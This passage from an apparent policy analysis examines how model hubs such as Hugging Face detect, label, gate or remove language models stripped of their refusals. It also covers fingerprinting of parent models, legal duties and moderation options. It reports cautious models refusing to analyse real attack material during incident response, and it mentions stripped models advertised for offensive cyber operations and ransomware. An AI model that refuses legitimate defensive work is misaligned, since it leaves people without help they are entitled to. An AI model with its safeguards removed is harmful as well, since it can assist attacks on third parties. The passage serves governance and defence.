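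Published methods that allow for reordered weights have done well at recognising related models. AWM, which compares weights without subtracting them entry by entry, made no errors in its test, but the test included only 90 unrelated pairs, so its actual false-match rate could still be as high as 3.3%. Finding the exact parent is harder. The REEF fingerprint failed to identify the parent for about a third of suspect models when the candidates included the parent's close relatives.

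A hub could therefore use the weights to find a model's family, then take the reference from that family's signed releases. If the declared parent belongs to a different family, the hub has good reason to ask the uploader about the mismatch before running any safety test.

Merges are harder to check because they have more than one parent. Averaging the toy matrix from earlier with its abliterated copy gives a matrix that differs from the original by the rows (−1, −0.5) and (0, 0), which is half the original edit. The rank-one energy of this difference is still 1, since scaling doesn't affect the score, but the activation-gap ratio is 0.5 instead of 0. If the abliterated copy had also gone through ordinary fine-tuning, the energy would probably be lower too. A hub should record every parent of a merge and check each one.

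### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository for malware at each commit, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. It also scans for secrets, such as passwords left in a file by mistake, and for dangerous pickle files. Pickle is a Python format for saving data, and opening a pickle file can run code hidden in it. Hugging Face built its own pickle scanner and added outside ones because of this risk, according to its *Third-party scanner* documentation, which also warns that other formats have similar weaknesses. Cisco has agreed to scan every public file on the Hugging Face hub with an updated version of the ClamAV antivirus engine.

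Malware scans protect the downloader's computer from hostile code. A stripped model has different weights in the same matrices and needs no hostile code, so a scanner that passes it has worked correctly. Users could easily mistake the clean result for an assessment of the model's behaviour.

Hugging Face's list of security scans doesn't include one for activations or weight differences, and no other hub or cloud provider appears to have announced running one in production. Google released its scanner without naming any registry that had adopted it or announcing an integration with its own cloud services, such as Google Kubernetes Engine.

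The number of false flags and the lack of a clear rule about correct flags are probably bigger obstacles than computing time. Nvidia's chief executive says Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). At 10 to 40 seconds per model, Google's scanner would need between 8,300 and 33,000 hours on one graphics card, or between three and a half days and two weeks on 100 cards. Loading the files would add time, but many of the models don't process language and could be left out.

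### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face's content policy, in a version dated April 2025, allows the company to remove content, disable access to it, and suspend or close accounts. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks platforms' terms, captured that version in August 2026.

Two of the prohibitions quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* could apply to a stripped model. They cover content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* adds harassment, hate speech, terrorist content, sexual content made without consent and violations of privacy. None of these clauses mentions uncensored or abliterated models.

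The first prohibition depends on purpose. A general chat model without refusals will write malware if asked, but its maker may have designed it to answer medical questions or write violent fiction. The repository's name and description are better evidence of purpose than any internal measurement.

The policy also requires uploaders to take steps to minimise the risk of others using their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This requirement comes closer to covering safeguard removal in general, since abliteration is rarely selective. But one of ConductAtlas's headings links the requirement to Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

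Another clause lets Hugging Face moderate further kinds of content as machine learning changes. Hugging Face could presumably use it to restrict stripped models without rewriting its policy. According to ConductAtlas, the clause doesn't define the criteria, the process or any notice to the uploader.

Hugging Face has long preferred minimal intervention. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it named consent as a core value and favoured settling disputes between users and repository owners through open discussion, "intervening only when necessary". These priorities suit complaints from identifiable people, such as someone whose face appears in an image model, but the potential victims of a stripped language model usually don't know it exists.

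### Hugging Face's record

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker reports that the same uploader still offered several other models on the hub as unrestricted or abliterated, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could access by accepting conditions. Another uploader's version, described as built for offensive cybersecurity, also stayed up. Its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

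A rule based on purpose would explain why Hugging Face tolerates general uncensored models, but not why it left up a model whose description advertises attacks. Perhaps nobody had reported that model, or the company was still deciding. One known removal is too little evidence to infer a standard from, and Hugging Face may have removed others without publicity.

Stokel-Walker's July count of more than 6,500 stripped models looks plausible. It is lower than 10a Labs' March total, but it covers only models with one of three tags. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) repeats the figure but credits Stokel-Walker's outlet, so it isn't independent confirmation.

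In 2022, Hugging Face restricted a model in stages. A user had uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. The company first turned off the interactive demo and one-click deployment, which made the model harder for less technical people to use, and later blocked all access. It had no content policy for such a case at the time.

Image models have been a harder test of the hub's enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that a European watchdog found that seven of nine top image tools on the hub would undress a woman when given a plain prompt, and that only 3% had any moderation. Hugging Face's policy explicitly restricts sexual content made without consent. If enforcement is this patchy under a fairly clear rule, a new rule on stripped models would achieve little without people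 and tools to enforce it.

Nvidia may soon influence how Hugging Face handles stripped models. It announced an agreement on 3 September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, promises that the hub will remain open and support open-weight models from every developer. That promise would still allow the hub to host stripped models, label them or restrict them.

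### What the law requires

European law puts few duties on a person who removes a model's safeguards. The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, and a person who modifies such a model can become the provider of the modified version. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

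A threshold of one third of the original training compute would miss the removal of refusals, which takes far less computation. Training takes roughly 6 operations per weight per token, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. An hour of fine-tuning on a consumer graphics card doing 100 trillion operations a second takes 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is below the threshold by a factor of more than 600,000. Abliteration involves no training.

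Hosts have duties under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. A hosting service must let people report illegal content and must give uploaders reasons when it restricts their material. It is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor uploads, so it doesn't require a hub to scan activations. Hosts that investigate voluntarily and in good faith don't lose their exemption from liability just for doing so.

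The Act leaves it to other EU and national laws to define what is illegal. A hub would therefore probably not have to remove a model because of a report that it refuses nothing, but it could have to if the report said that someone had built the model to produce child sexual abuse material.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and protects removals made in good faith. It has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property. Congress wrote it in 1996 with text in mind, and it is less certain how far it covers model weights. Someone who uses a model stripped of its safeguards to break into a computer can be prosecuted for the break-in under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that does not make hosting the model an offence.

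Both legal systems therefore leave hubs a good deal of freedom over stripped models.

### Responses to a flag

Hugging Face lists several responses to a flagged repository that are milder than removal. It can lower the repository's visibility, ask the owner to make it private, or gate it so that users must meet a condition before downloading.

| Response | Effect on users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
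| Label | They see that refusals are weak or missing | People who want such a model can search for the label |
| Request for explanation | None until the uploader replies | A dishonest uploader can invent a reason |
| Lower visibility | They need the model's name or a link | Links spread easily |
| Gating | They accept conditions or wait for approval | Anyone admitted can share a copy |
| Removal | They have to find the model elsewhere | Existing copies remain in use |
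| Refusal to serve | They have to run the model themselves | People with suitable hardware lose little |

The best remedy for a mislabelled model is a label that corrects the wrong information. Hugging Face already has a "Not For All Audiences" tag for violent and sexual material. Because flags are often wrong, the wording of a label matters. "Tampered" implies an intention that no detector can measure. A label that reports test results, such as "This model refused 2 of 20 harmful requests, compared with 18 for the official version", remains accurate even if the uploader weakened the refusals by accident.

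Asking the uploader for an explanation takes more staff time but can resolve cases that measurements can't. The uploader might explain that a low-rank edit made the model safer, or name a different parent that the hub can check. The hub should ask privately at first. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, so an outside researcher who reported a false alarm would publicly accuse an innocent person. If the flag was correct, the report would warn a dishonest uploader.

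GitHub has more experience with material that helps both attackers and defenders. It tries to contact the owners of security projects it restricts, lifts restrictions where feasible and offers an appeal. GitHub looks at the whole project, including its configuration and marketing, when it enforces its rules on AI tools for making abusive material. Hugging Face could handle a flag in the same way, treating the measurements as one piece of evidence. It already accepts complaints about its moderation decisions, and users can also take these complaints to a certified outside dispute body.

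A hub can more easily justify removing a model when the uploader openly advertises it for attacks, because the hub doesn't have to infer the model's purpose.

### Should hubs host stripped models at all?

Weidmann, who developed Heretic, says most demand for stripped models comes from legitimate research, according to 何. He has an obvious interest in that being true, and download counts can't confirm it because they don't record what people do with the models. But some uses are legitimate. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who worries about their free distribution, accepts that the models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

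Model refusals can hinder defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, the company first tried and failed to analyse the intrusion with leading models available through commercial interfaces. The analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack material, which a cautious model is likely to refuse to process. Boudier advises security teams to have an open model ready on their own machines.

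This is a good argument for open weights, but a weaker one for hosting weights stripped of their refusals on a public hub. An open model with its refusals intact might have been enough, or the company could have removed them privately. Fasano and colleagues also expect GLM-5.3's capabilities to help defenders as well as attackers, but they were writing about the official release.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology quoted by 何, thinks the risks of stripped models outweigh their potential benefits, and points out that developers lose control of a model once it is released. Woodward accepts the common reply that determined criminals can strip a model themselves, but sees a difference between doing so privately and offering the result to everyone. The size of that difference depends on the model. Heretic can strip a small model with a single command, but larger models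 take more hardware and sometimes more skill. A ready-made stripped version of GLM-5.3 therefore probably helps an ordinary criminal more than a stripped 8-billion-parameter Llama does.

Weidmann calls safety alignment "censorship", and some refusals fit that description, such as Chinese models' refusals on political subjects. A hub that removed every model with weakened refusals could remove one whose maker had targeted only refusals of this kind. A behavioural test with results sorted by subject would help to distinguish that model from one that also assists with malware, but measuring the activation gap along a single direction probably wouldn't.

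Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like research on how users could adapt a model without removing all its safeguards, as a middle way between models that their developers fully control and models with nearly every restriction removed. Anthropic took a different middle way with Claude Mythos Preview, which it first gave only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic could limit access because it kept the weights. A hosting platform can screen people before they download a model from a gated repository, but it can't control what they do with the model afterwards.

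When one host removes a model, users can also upload it to another. After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that recreate real people's likenesses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Stripped language models could move just as easily, and some are available without a hub. For example, the startup Abliteration AI serves its own stripped GLM-5.3 and markets it to red teams and government contractors, along with a gateway where customers set their own rules and keep audit records.

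Still, a model usually loses some of its audience when it moves elsewhere. Casper and colleagues note that ending a model's distribution can make it much less accessible, even though existing copies remain in use. This matters most for models that casual users would otherwise find through a search.

When a model is mislabelled, the people who have already downloaded it most need to know. A gated repository can keep a record of who accepted its conditions, so the hub could warn them. For an open repository, the hub could leave a notice at the old address, where some downloaders might look for an update.
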